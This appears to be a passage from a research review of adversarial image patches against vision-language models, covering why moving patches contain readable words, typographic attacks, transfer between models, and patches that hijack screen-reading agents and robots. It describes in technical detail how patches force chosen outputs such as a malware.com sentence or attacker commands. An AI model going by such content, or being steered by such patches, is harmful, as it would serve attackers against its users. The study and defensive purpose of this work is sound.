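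The closest test on CLIP suggests that random shifts alone are not enough to produce coherent images. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimised whole images until CLIP's output matched a written description. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise. Adding random shifts of up to 56 pixels each way, random noise and three CLIP models together produced some structure but no coherent picture. Natural-looking images appeared only when they also built each image as a sum of layers, ranging from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame to full resolution, though they call the shifts and noise crucial too. *Feature Visualization* likewise found that small transformations worked best when combined with a general penalty on fine detail.

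Bailey and colleagues used no layers, so this experiment would lead one to expect roughly what appears in their patches: scattered words and objects rather than a coherent scene. The experiment does not isolate the effect of position, though, because the intermediate images were made using shifts, noise and several models together.

One set of patches may be a counter-example. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained patches to make a classifier choose a given label wherever they were placed in the image. Shao trained a small convolutional network to generate the patch instead of adjusting its pixels directly. On the transformer ViT-B/16, success rose from 6.7% with 48-pixel patches to 69.6% at 64 pixels and 97.1% at 80 pixels, or 13% of the image. Changing the patches' overall colour made almost no difference. Shao does not describe any words or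 objects in them. If they contain none, a transformer can respond to a meaningless pattern wherever it lies, and moving patches need no nameable features. But Shao was not looking for such features, and one label is a much simpler target than a full sentence.

### Other differences between the patches

The moving patches differed from the other images in more than position, as the training settings for the fixed sentence show.

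| | Stationary patches | Moving patches | Unconstrained images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Fixed | Random | Fixed |
| Width | 40 to 100 pixels | 120 to 200 pixels | 224 pixels |
| Learning rate | 3 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Training prompts | Alpaca | Alpaca | Alpaca |
| Nameable features | None seen | Words and objects | None seen |

The smallest moving patch has 44% more pixels than the largest stationary one, so the features may simply need a larger area. The unconstrained images were larger still and showed no such features, but they don't rule this out because their learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step changes the colours, was a hundred times lower. For the fixed sentence, Bailey and colleagues trained large regions at the higher rate only when the patches moved, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of random positions from that of a large area combined with large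 steps.

The amount of training may also matter. *Feature Visualization* notes that long optimisation tends to bring out some of what a neuron detects, even among the noise. Bailey and colleagues kept the version of each image that did best on a set of validation prompts. An easy attack can reach a perfect score early, while a moving patch may keep improving for hours. Random positions might therefore produce the features only indirectly, by making training last longer.

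The variety of prompts is a weaker explanation. A patch might need a clear message to work for thousands of different requests, but stationary patches and unconstrained images trained on the same prompts did not develop readable words. Training on many prompts may still be necessary for the effect, since Bailey and colleagues did not train a moving patch on just one.

CLIP's ability to read text explains why words in particular appear. Its training pictures came with captions, and many pictures on the web contain writing. Fort and Whitaker found that CLIP tended to spell out the description it was meant to illustrate. To stop this, they also pushed the image away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". CLIP can probably recognise a printed word in any position. However, the stationary patches used the same encoder, so reading ability alone cannot explain why only the moving ones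 showed words.

A model that can read words in an image also may not let them influence its answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues placed red text such as 'Answer "No"' near the centre of images. The text changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers for 92% of images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it did so for only 9%, slightly fewer than the sideways shifts did.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

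The evidence lacks a comparison with a stationary patch as large as a successful moving one. An experimenter could train a set of 160-pixel patches with the same photograph, prompts, learning rate and number of steps, moving half of them and keeping the rest in one place. People who don't know the target sentence, and a text-recognition program, would then try to read the patches. If only the moving patches contained readable words, that would support the position hypothesis, whereas words in both kinds would suggest that area, step size or length of training was responsible. Repeating the comparison with a single prompt would show whether variety in the prompts matters.

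A variant of the experiment could separate the effect of CLIP's grid of 14-pixel squares from other effects of position. A 160-pixel patch has 25 positions with the same alignment to that grid. One patch could be trained on those positions and another on 25 positions with different alignments. If only the second patch developed words, changes in alignment would be the likely cause. If both did, moving between parts of the image would be enough to produce them.

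Changing the encoder would also test the hypothesis. If CLIP's reading ability produces the writing, an encoder trained without captions, such as DINOv2, should give patches with objects but few words. The design in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) gives about 99% consistent results when an image shifts by fractions of a pixel and wraps around at the edges. Meaningless textures should survive the averaging much better with such an encoder, so if the position hypothesis is right, moving patches would contain fewer readable words and objects. For either test, someone would first have to train a language model to use the new encoder's output.

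## Are the visible features what fools the model?

When a moving patch that shows the word "malware" makes LLaVA write "malware.com", the model may have read the word and repeated it, or it may have responded to fine patterns in the same pixels that nobody notices. The optimisation program adjusted those patterns as freely as it adjusted the letters. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the visible features "may in fact be driving the hijacking behavior", because the moving patches kept working under added noise, as readable content would. This evidence is indirect, because it suggests that the attack does not depend on delicate detail, but not that it depends on the words.

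### What would count as evidence

The most direct test is to reproduce the visible content without optimisation. For a patch that shows "malware", an experimenter can print the word in ordinary type on a square of the same size. If this plain version fools the model as often, the word alone is enough. The experimenter can also erase the word and keep the other patterns to see whether the attack needs it, though letters and texture share the same pixels and are hard to separate. Someone with access to the parameters can look for the parts of the network that respond to writing, switch them off and try the patch again. A blank square shows how much of the effect comes from covering the picture. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* uses blacked-out squares to find the places in a picture that an answer depends on most.

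The few words that people could read in the moving patches may be necessary for the attack, but they do not determine the attacker's whole sentence. Unless the rest of the sentence was also legible, it must have come from something else. Bailey and colleagues did not report a test with plain type.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Hidden patterns are a serious alternative because classifiers rely on them even for ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

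E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still helps after the worst change δ that the rules allow:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training reinforces any useful feature, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

To show that such textures carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on ordinary ones. With randomly chosen new labels, it got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6%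 after normal training. In a harder variant, they gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

Other attacks seem to use no general information. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new classifier could not learn to recognise ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features should not be called features, because if they were as useful as natural content, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

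The boundary between meaningful and meaningless patterns may also be unclear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but informative parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A patch full of whisker-like strokes could then look like texture to a person but strongly indicate a cat to a classifier.

Whether a feature is robust also depends on which changes an attacker is allowed to make. An attacker can hardly add a legible word to a photograph with faint noise, but can do so with a patch, so a model's response to writing may be robust to noise and still easy to exploit with a patch.

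### Patches made with an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, set out to make patches with recognisable content, so that people could learn from them what a classifier responds to. Instead of adjusting pixels, they used BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures through a series of layers, and perturbed the values inside one of those layers. A change there alters shapes and objects rather than single pixels. The program looks for the perturbation

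δ̂ = argmin E[ L( C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y ) + R ]

where C is the classifier, y the target label and L the cross-entropy loss. The operator A generates the patch, transforms it by t and inserts it into image x at position l. The average runs over images, transformations and positions, so these are moving patches. R always includes a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine patterns. Optional "disguise" terms push the patch to look realistic, to resemble some definite object, and not to resemble the target.

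The patches were squares covering 1/16 of the image, and the classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Casper and colleagues also made irregularly shaped patches by altering a region of a fully generated image and cutting it out, but square patches generally worked best.

They compared seven ways of making a patch, one of which adjusted the pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues had done. All seven used the same transformations and the same penalty on fine detail. For each method they collected 250 patches that the classifier did not label as the target when given the patch alone, inserted each into 100 images and recorded the classifier's average confidence in the target. The pixel-level patches were the least effective, and they contained more fine detail and less coherent objects. Patches with recognisable content can evidently also be effective attacks. However, the selection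 may have exaggerated the difference, because the classifier probably labels a strong pixel-level patch as the target even on its own, and such patches were excluded.

Casper and colleagues then generated 100 more disguised patches, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The model's mean confidence in the target was 0.312, more than half its confidence when the patches were inserted digitally, but it varied greatly between photographs (standard deviation 0.318). Printing and photographing destroy fine detail, which suggests that coarse content caused much of the effect. But the patches had been trained under blur, noise and changes of colour and perspective, and such training can also make a meaningless pattern robust to those changes.

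### Plain pictures and a traffic light

These patches could work through what Casper and colleagues call their "interpretable qualities" or through "hidden motifs". As a baseline, they shrank ordinary photographs of the target class to patch size and inserted them in the same way. Mean confidence in the target was 0.0024 for these photographs and 0.0018 for squares cut from the centre of such photographs. An equal split among ImageNet's thousand labels would give 0.001, so the photographs had almost no effect. The printed patches averaged 130 times as much, but they were the best ten of 100.

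Recognisable content alone is therefore usually not enough to fool a classifier. Brown and colleagues found the same with their toaster, and Iablochnikov and Rogachev with their picture of a real cake. The optimised patches may still have worked through visible content rather than hidden patterns. A classifier that gives one label per image can label either the patch or the main object, and an optimised patch might make the first more likely by exaggerating visible content, with stronger colours or many repeated parts.

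The content that works best may also have no obvious connection with the target. Casper and colleagues trained patches, this time without the disguise terms, to make the classifier label bees as flies, and noticed coloured circles in the results. So they pasted a natural photograph of a traffic light into a picture that the classifier had labelled "bee" with 55% confidence, and the label changed to "fly" with 97% confidence. Nobody had optimised the traffic light's pixels, so ordinary visible content was enough in this picture. Pasting in a blue object similarly made the classifier label Indian elephants as African ones.

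The rest of the picture mattered too. When Casper and colleagues generated images to excite the "fly" label as strongly as possible, with no bee present, the images contained little that resembled a traffic light. Coloured circles apparently count as evidence for a fly mainly when the image also contains a bee. The seemingly unrelated creature's face in Bailey and colleagues' patches could likewise have contributed to the attack.

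These copy/paste tests show that nameable content can fool a classifier, but not how often it does. For most pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures, and they displayed the six images, out of 50, in which the target's confidence rose most. Bees and flies are also similar, so a smaller change was enough to switch the classifier's label than would be needed to switch it from "table" to "toaster". It is unclear whether "traffic light" is the right name for what the classifier used, since any three coloured discs might have worked as well. The network had learned the association, whatever it was, and Casper and colleagues found that further training on attacked images made networks more accurate on them.

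### Written words

The evidence that visible content alone can fool a model is much stronger for words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined single units inside CLIP. According to OpenAI, where the team worked, one unit responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and dollar signs on a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The Decoder shows an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note reading "iPod". Such typographic attacks require only pen and paper. The note contains no optimised texture, so the word itself must be responsible.

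Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (*SCAM*, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. As a control, they painted over the word in the note's colour and left everything else unchanged. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word.

| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
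| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The first row is the encoder that Bailey and colleagues used. With the writing visible, it matched about 60% of the photographs to the written word rather than the actual object. Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average, and larger notes reduced it more. Vision-language models with larger language models were generally less affected.

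This test favours the attack because the written word is one of the two answers the model can choose. A hijacking patch has to make the model abandon the user's request and write something new. *QuISE* (2026) distinguishes text that a model treats as evidence about the picture from text that redirects it as an instruction, and cites earlier studies in which text also had the second effect. LLaVA seems much less susceptible to instructions, since the written command that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested rarely changed its answers. So the words in the moving patches could well have influenced LLaVA, but the rest of the pattern was probably also needed to make it write a full sentence chosen by the attacker.

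### When people and models respond to different things

A word that people can easily read may have no influence on a model. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, laid two texts over each other, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. People read both completely in 96% of the images. Six models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined text but read the shaded text correctly at most 1% of the time, even with instructions on how to look for it. Shrinking the images to 64 pixels removed the outlines, and the same models then read the shaded text 94% to 100% of the time.

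So the models could read the soft letters, but not when sharper ones were present. İncidelen and colleagues measured transcription rather than attacks, and they used one style of lettering. Still, if a patch contains the blurry word "malware" over crisp texture, a model might respond only to the texture.

A model may also report an object that people would not recognise. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) re-tested pictures that an image generator had drawn from descriptions of stop signs without one or more of the usual shape, colour, text and pattern, in all 15 combinations. The object detector YOLOv5 still reported some of them as stop signs. It detected one picture with 0.80 confidence in one street scene but missed the same picture in another. A generator asked for a "square stop sign" may keep other traces of a real one, so the pictures may not isolate the effect of removing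 these features. But nobody had optimised the pictures against the detector, so patterns that merely accompany an object can be enough for a detection.

The most informative test of the moving patches would examine the model's internal workings. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots misled by printed labels, describes research that traced CLIP's sensitivity to writing to specialised attention heads in its later layers. These heads pass information about the text to the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the components responsible and suppresses them without retraining the model. If suppression stopped moving patches that contain words but not stationary patches without them, that would show that the words help fool the model. The experiment would be harder with LLaVA because its language model receives the vectors for the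 image's grid squares instead of the class token. Researchers would first have to find out how writing affects those vectors.

### When is a patch "semantic"?

Researchers often call an attack semantic when people can recognise a meaning in it, but they apply the word to different things. In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a semantic attack changes a nameable property of the whole image, such as the thickness of the pen strokes in a digit or the smile on a face. The attacker changes one value in a compressed code of the image, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the altered code. In one example, the classifier labels a 7 with altered strokes as a 1. Bailey and colleagues' program, by contrast, changed colour values without regard to meaning, and the words emerged during that process.

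For patches, "semantic" is best treated as a matter of degree, measured by how much of the effect remains when a plain version of the same content replaces the optimised one. The handwritten "iPod" keeps all of its effect because the attack is already plain writing. A picture of a real cake had about a fifth of the optimised patch's success rate, and Casper and colleagues' plain target pictures had almost no effect. Nobody has measured this for the words in the moving patches.

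The degree can even change with the patch's size. One of Casper and colleagues' patches, made to trigger the label "pufferfish", clearly shows a crane, and the classifier labels it a crane when it fills the image. But its colours and markings also resemble a pufferfish's, and these may influence the classifier more when the patch is small and the crane's details have faded. Casper and colleagues note that people find it much easier to spot such a resemblance when they know the target label.

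They count an attack as successful when the classifier's answer differs from a person's. By that standard, a patch that plainly shows a pufferfish is "arguably not adversarial", since "pufferfish" is a reasonable answer. Some of their "barbershop" patches contained barber's pole stripes, which is also a sensible association.

Whether a vision-language model's answer is an error depends on the user's question. "Malware" is correct if the user asks what is written in the picture. But if the user asks for a recipe and gets an invitation to visit malware.com, the answer is wrong, however clearly the patch displays the address. A plainly printed command that had this effect would be just as much an attack, even though it took no optimisation to make.

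## Do these patches work on models they were not made for?

An attacker who calculates gradients needs the model's parameters, and companies keep the parameters of most leading models secret. A patch is therefore much more dangerous if its maker can train it on a public model and use it against a private one. There is some reason to expect this to work with moving patches, because they contain readable words and different models learn to read the same words, while a fine texture may exploit a quirk of one set of parameters. Bailey and colleagues tested whether their attacks worked on other models but did not include moving patches in those tests, so the evidence has to come from other attacks.

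Researchers use "transfer" to mean success on new prompts, new images or new models, and success of one kind is weak evidence of success of another. The larger moving patches worked well on unseen prompts, but new images are harder. Aichberger and colleagues' patches failed on new screenshots unless their training had been varied.

HardPatch, the method in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its score is the similarity between the model's answer and the target text, on a scale from 0 to 1. On BLIP-2, the attack usually scored about 0.84, but it scored 0.78 with unfamiliar prompts, 0.72 to 0.74 with pictures from a different collection, and 0.68 with both.

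### A chosen sentence on a second model

Bailey and colleagues trained images on LLaVA-13B to make it output the malware sentence, then tried them on BLIP-2. They also did the reverse. The success rate was 0% in both directions.

Bailey and colleagues then trained one image on both LLaVA-13B and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B by minimising the sum of the two models' losses. The image forced the sentence in 99.8% of tests on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, so one image can control two models. It again scored 0% on BLIP-2, which they had not used to calculate the gradients. They had tried several learning rates and starting images and reported the run with the lowest final loss on BLIP-2, so even a choice that favoured transfer produced no successes.

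The image had some effect on BLIP-2, whose loss on the target sentence fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4 during training. If the loss is an average per token, which seems likely given its size, the typical probability of a correct token rose from 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. That is still far too low for the model to produce the exact sentence.

Strict scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because a much larger study with looser scoring also found almost no transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 40 models and optimised whole images to make a model comply with harmful requests. Another model judged how harmful and helpful the answers were, so the answers did not need any particular wording. Every image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on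 other models, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Images trained on eight models at once worked on all eight and on none outside the group. The exceptions were models nearly identical to the ones attacked, such as a slightly later version of the same model from the same training run.

### Why control of one model may not carry over

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain these failures with two simplified networks. The first turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and takes a weighted sum of its entries:

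f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same change δ directly to each network's internal vector, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which are generally different.

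If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions, the change that most strongly affects the first network affects the second, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) times as much, or about 1.1% when H is 5,000. Half the time the effect is also in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that images act like changes to the internal vector in models such as LLaVA. They found that the vectors reaching the language model differed greatly between models, even for the same pictures.

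The comparison is imperfect, because every model receives the image in the same form. If two models treated all images alike, any adversarial image would work equally well on both, so transfer depends on which images they treat alike. Models tend to interpret ordinary pictures the same way because they all learn from pictures with matching text. Nothing in that training makes the same strange pattern produce a sentence about malware.com in every model. An attack that changes what a picture appears to show should therefore transfer much better than one that forces a chosen sentence.

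Bailey and colleagues made a similar distinction. They noted that two earlier attacks that transferred had changed the "data" in an image, while they were trying to hide "instructions" in it, so they did not expect the earlier methods to work for their attack without further changes.

### Changing what a picture appears to show

Zhao and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence that apparent content transfers to other models. Their attack starts with an ordinary photograph and a target picture of something else. A program changes each colour value in the photograph by at most 16/255, so that four public CLIP encoders give it output vectors similar to the target's. The attacker then gives the altered photograph to a commercial model whose parameters they cannot access.

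The attack improves on an earlier method, M-Attack, which compared one random crop of the photograph with one random crop of the target at each step. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive steps were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to 0 on a scale where identical directions score 1. A change that helped one crop therefore did almost nothing for the next, even though the two crops shared many pixels.

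The first cause they identify is the vision transformer's sensitivity to its grid. Its gradient is concentrated in small spikes, which no longer line up when the crop moves. With the target held fixed, gradient similarity fell below 0.1 once the area shared by two crops was less than 80% of the area they covered together. For two 224-pixel crops, a sideways shift of 25 pixels is enough. The gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed much more consistent. The second cause is that cropping the target changes the goal at every step, sometimes by cutting out the object the attack is meant to imitate.

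The main remedy is to average the gradients from ten crops at each step. Zhao and colleagues show that the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ̄σ²

where σ² is the variance for a single crop and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts of the gradients. Averaging cannot remove the second term. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound for ten crops is about a fifth of σ², and even an unlimited number of crops can't bring it below a tenth. The new method also crops the target only slightly, adds two similar pictures as extra targets, and carries gradients over from earlier steps. Together these changes raised the similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2.

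| Model attacked | M-Attack | New method | New method, all keywords present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

In the first two columns of results, an attack succeeds if a judge model gives the answer a similarity score above 0.3. In the last column, it succeeds only if the answer matches every keyword that people assigned to the target picture. So commercial models often report the target's general subject, but much less often its details. The method also reached 97% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 98% on OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons about images. Sometimes o3 pointed out odd marks in the picture but still answered as if the picture showed the target. With a limit of 4/255, no attack exceeded 20% on the GPT-6 models.

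Averaging over crops also improved transfer between models. Without it, success fell from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Moving patches are trained with a similar average, so they may also transfer better than stationary ones. This evidence is indirect, because the noise stays in one place while the crop moves, and because the noise is meant to change a description rather than force a sentence.

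### Noise made against hardened encoders

Spoiling a description is easier than replacing it with a chosen one. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) added noise to pictures so that the encoder's vectors for the grid squares pointed as far as possible from their original directions. They needed no target and no access to the language model. They made some of the noise with the standard CLIP encoder and some with TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP that other researchers had hardened by training them on attacked images (adversarial training).

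They then tested the altered pictures on models with other encoders, using noise of up to 16/255. The scores below measure how closely the models' captions matched captions written by people, so a lower score means a more successful attack.

| Encoder used to make the noise | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Standard CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
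| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Noise made with standard CLIP lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only about 5%, while noise made with FARE lowered them by 33% and 27%. When LLaVA-1.5 used FARE as its encoder, noise made with standard CLIP reduced its score only from 102.4 to 100.4, even though FARE is a version of CLIP.

Mei and colleagues suggest that a hardened encoder does not respond to superficial patterns, so the optimisation has to make large changes to meaningful features, which other encoders also respond to. As evidence, they found that noise made with FARE moved standard CLIP's vectors a long way, while noise made with standard CLIP barely moved FARE's.

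Optimising a patch at random positions may have a similar effect, because it also prevents reliance on fragile patterns. But a pattern can resist faint noise without resisting movement, and vice versa. The attacks also only had to make the captions worse, so these results do not show that a particular message would transfer.

Attacks with simple goals also transfer in other settings. The ImageNet-Patch collection contains patches meant to fool many image classifiers, X-Transfer uses single noise patterns against many CLIP encoders, and some patches disrupt robot models they were not made for.

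### Patches made by querying the model

If a model is available to the public, an attacker without its parameters can send it many slightly different images and learn from the outputs, instead of relying on transfer. Liu, Yang and colleagues used this approach in *Pandora's Box* (2024) to make a patch meant to work on any picture and for any task. Their program first tries random places and patterns, keeps the best combination, then improves the pattern without moving it.

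HardPatch also queries the model, first to rank the 49 squares of a picture by how much the answer depends on each. It then fills the most influential square with random noise and tries 200 small variations of that noise. A text encoder compares each answer with the target text, and HardPatch moves the noise towards the average of the variations that brought the answer closer. If 100 rounds are not enough, it adds another square, up to four in total (8% of the picture).

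Covering the most important parts of a picture could by itself make a model answer "Unknown", which was the usual target. The HardPatch experiments therefore included a control that blacked out the squares without adding a pattern. On BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, the control answers' similarity to the target was 0.46 to 0.48, not much higher than for untouched pictures. With the optimised patterns, it was 0.84 to 0.87, so most of the effect clearly came from the patterns rather than from covering parts of the picture.

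This control does not test transfer, because the program made the patches by querying the same models it attacked. Most of the experiments also limited the change to 16/255, so the patterns were more like faint noise in a few squares than patches with freely chosen colours. HardPatch worked on closed models, scoring 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5, but these are similarity scores, not success rates.

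Queries can also be used to make patches that force exact wording. Liu, Chen and Hu made printable patches this way in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). They started from natural pictures and trained the patches to withstand rotation, rescaling and changes of light. On four public models, the answer exactly matched "I don't know" in 84.5% to 90.1% of tests. A model might give this common reply to any confusing picture, so forcing it is probably easier than forcing an unfamiliar web address.

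One direct test of patch transfer suggests that a chosen reply can sometimes carry over to other models. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes patches designed to make a model answer "I am sorry". Patches made on one model worked better on three other models than they did on pictures from a different collection. To get an apology, or a reply like "I don't know", a patch may need to do little more than make the picture seem impossible to interpret. The result suggests that whether a reply transfers depends on how unusual it is.

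### Would the readable words carry over?

Written text is the clearest example of a nameable feature that affects many models. Westerhoff and colleagues' sticky notes were not optimised for any model, yet they misled many, although they misled CLIP far more often than GPT-4o. Some models may be little influenced by a feature even if every model recognises it.

Iablochnikov and Rogachev's experiment comes closest to testing whether moving patches transfer to other models. Their patches often made LLaVA-1.5 name the target object, although its language model played no part in the training. But the test was small, and LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, the kind of encoder they trained the patches on.

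On this evidence, a moving patch that shows "malware" and "download" could well lead a second model to mention those words when a user asks what is in the picture. It would be much less likely to make that model ignore an unrelated request and write the full target sentence. Researchers could test this by trying moving and stationary patches of the same size on a model that was not used to train them. They would need to record how often the model's answers contain words from the target and how far the loss falls, because the rate of exact matches would probably be 0% for both kinds of patch.

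The contrast between apparent content and chosen sentences may be less sharp than it looks, because the attack methods also differ. Zhao and colleagues used more encoders, better optimisation and a much more lenient definition of success than Bailey and colleagues. A fair comparison would pursue both goals with the same models, training and noise limit.

Zhao and colleagues' results also make the distinction between patches and faint noise less clear. A person would not notice a second picture in their noise, yet it leads several unrelated models to describe the same target. The noise therefore has meaning for the models, even though it contains no high-level features that a person could name. Patches can also lack recognisable content. HardPatch's patterns start as random noise, and Shao's movable patches may be another example.

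When a moving patch still works after a treatment that stops faint noise, its recognisable content is only one possible reason. The patch also changes each pixel far more than the noise does, and training it at random positions has removed its most fragile patterns. To isolate the effect of recognisable content, an experimenter would have to compare patches with and without it, and do the same for noise, while keeping the size of the change equal within each pair.

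## What happens when the patch is on a screen, a road or a robot's workbench?

In most of the experiments so far, a program pasted the patch into an image file. To fool a working system, an attacker has to put the patch on a web page or in a physical place, and a screenshot or camera then determines where it appears in the model's input. A social media post moves when the user scrolls, a poster moves across the view of a passing car, and a sticker on a workbench shifts in the image when somebody adjusts the robot's camera. The attacker's goal also differs between these settings, from producing an exact string of commands to causing any mistake, and this affects how large the patch has to be.

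### Agents that read the screen

A computer-using agent is a program that lets a vision-language model operate a computer. It sends the model a screenshot and carries out the mouse and keyboard commands the model returns. Aichberger and colleagues attack such agents with pictures they call Malicious Image Patches, such as a desktop background or a social media post. When a screenshot contains one of these pictures, the agent carries out the attacker's commands. The attacker does not need access to the user's prompt.

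These patches combine the two threat models because they cover a limited area (14% of the screenshot on the desktop and 12% on the social media page) and their colours must stay within 25/255 of the original picture. The screen parser is an extra obstacle. This software looks for buttons, icons and text, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them for the model. A box drawn across the patch would change its pixels, so Aichberger and colleagues made sure that the parser drew none there.

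The patches stayed in place while the rest of the screen varied. The desktop had different icons, or the feed had different posts below the attacker's, which was always at the top. Like moving patches, these patches have to work in changing surroundings, but their alignment with the encoder's grid never changes.

An attack succeeded only if the model wrote the attacker's whole program, 33 or 52 tokens long, without a mistake. The table shows the results as more of the situation differed from training. The ranges cover the different programs and settings.

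| New to the patch | Model always picks its likeliest token | Model picks tokens at random by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| Prompts, screenshots and screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Prompt and screenshots, reached after earlier steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |
| The vision-language model | 0% | 0% |

The third row shows the most realistic test. The user asked for a summary of the latest posts on a social media site, and the agent had to open a browser and find the site before it encountered the patch. By then, the prompt included a record of the agent's earlier actions, which probably explains much of the drop.

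The last row shows the attack's main limit. Aichberger and colleagues trained one patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once, which took about 74,000 steps, and it worked at least 91% of the time on each of them. It never worked on a fourth version that wasn't used in training, even though the three included one model of the same size as the fourth and a smaller one with the same kind of training.

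Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a patch with a one-in-a-million success rate could compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as popular as chatbots. This would require many of those agents to run on a model the attacker had used to train the patch. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the patch, spreading it like a computer worm, but they did not test this.

The Malicious Image Patch tests also did not include scrolling the page or resizing the window, either of which would move the patch. To keep working after scrolling, the patch would probably need to be trained on changing layouts, as Zhang and colleagues' pictures were.

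### A patch that attracts a robot's attention

A vision-language-action model turns a camera picture and an instruction, such as "pick up the blue cube", into movements of a robot arm. *When Robots Obey the Patch* describes the closest thing to a small moving patch for such models. The training program placed a 50-by-50-pixel patch, which covers 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, at random positions with random skew and rotation.

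The attacker has the parameters of one model, OpenVLA, and wants the patch to make other models fail at their tasks. It does not matter what the robot does instead. The program therefore ignores the robot's movements and tries to change the vectors that the language model receives:

maximise ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖₁ + λ · C

Here f(x) and f(x̃) are the vectors for the picture without and with the patch. The first term adds up the absolute differences between them, and C grows as the angle between them widens.

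The program also tries to draw the model's attention to the patch. Through attention, each word of the instruction takes in information from the picture's grid squares. For the words that matter most, the program compares attention with and without the patch and maximises

d_patch − λ′ · max(0, d_rest) − max(0, m − (d_patch − d_max))

where d_patch is the attention gained by squares under the patch, d_rest is the gain of all other squares together, d_max is the largest gain of any single other square, and m is a margin. The same formula applies wherever the patch lands. One more term makes the patch's vectors resemble those of movement words such as "open" and "left", and differ from those of the actual instruction.

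The tests made 100 attempts at each of the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a robot simulator. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

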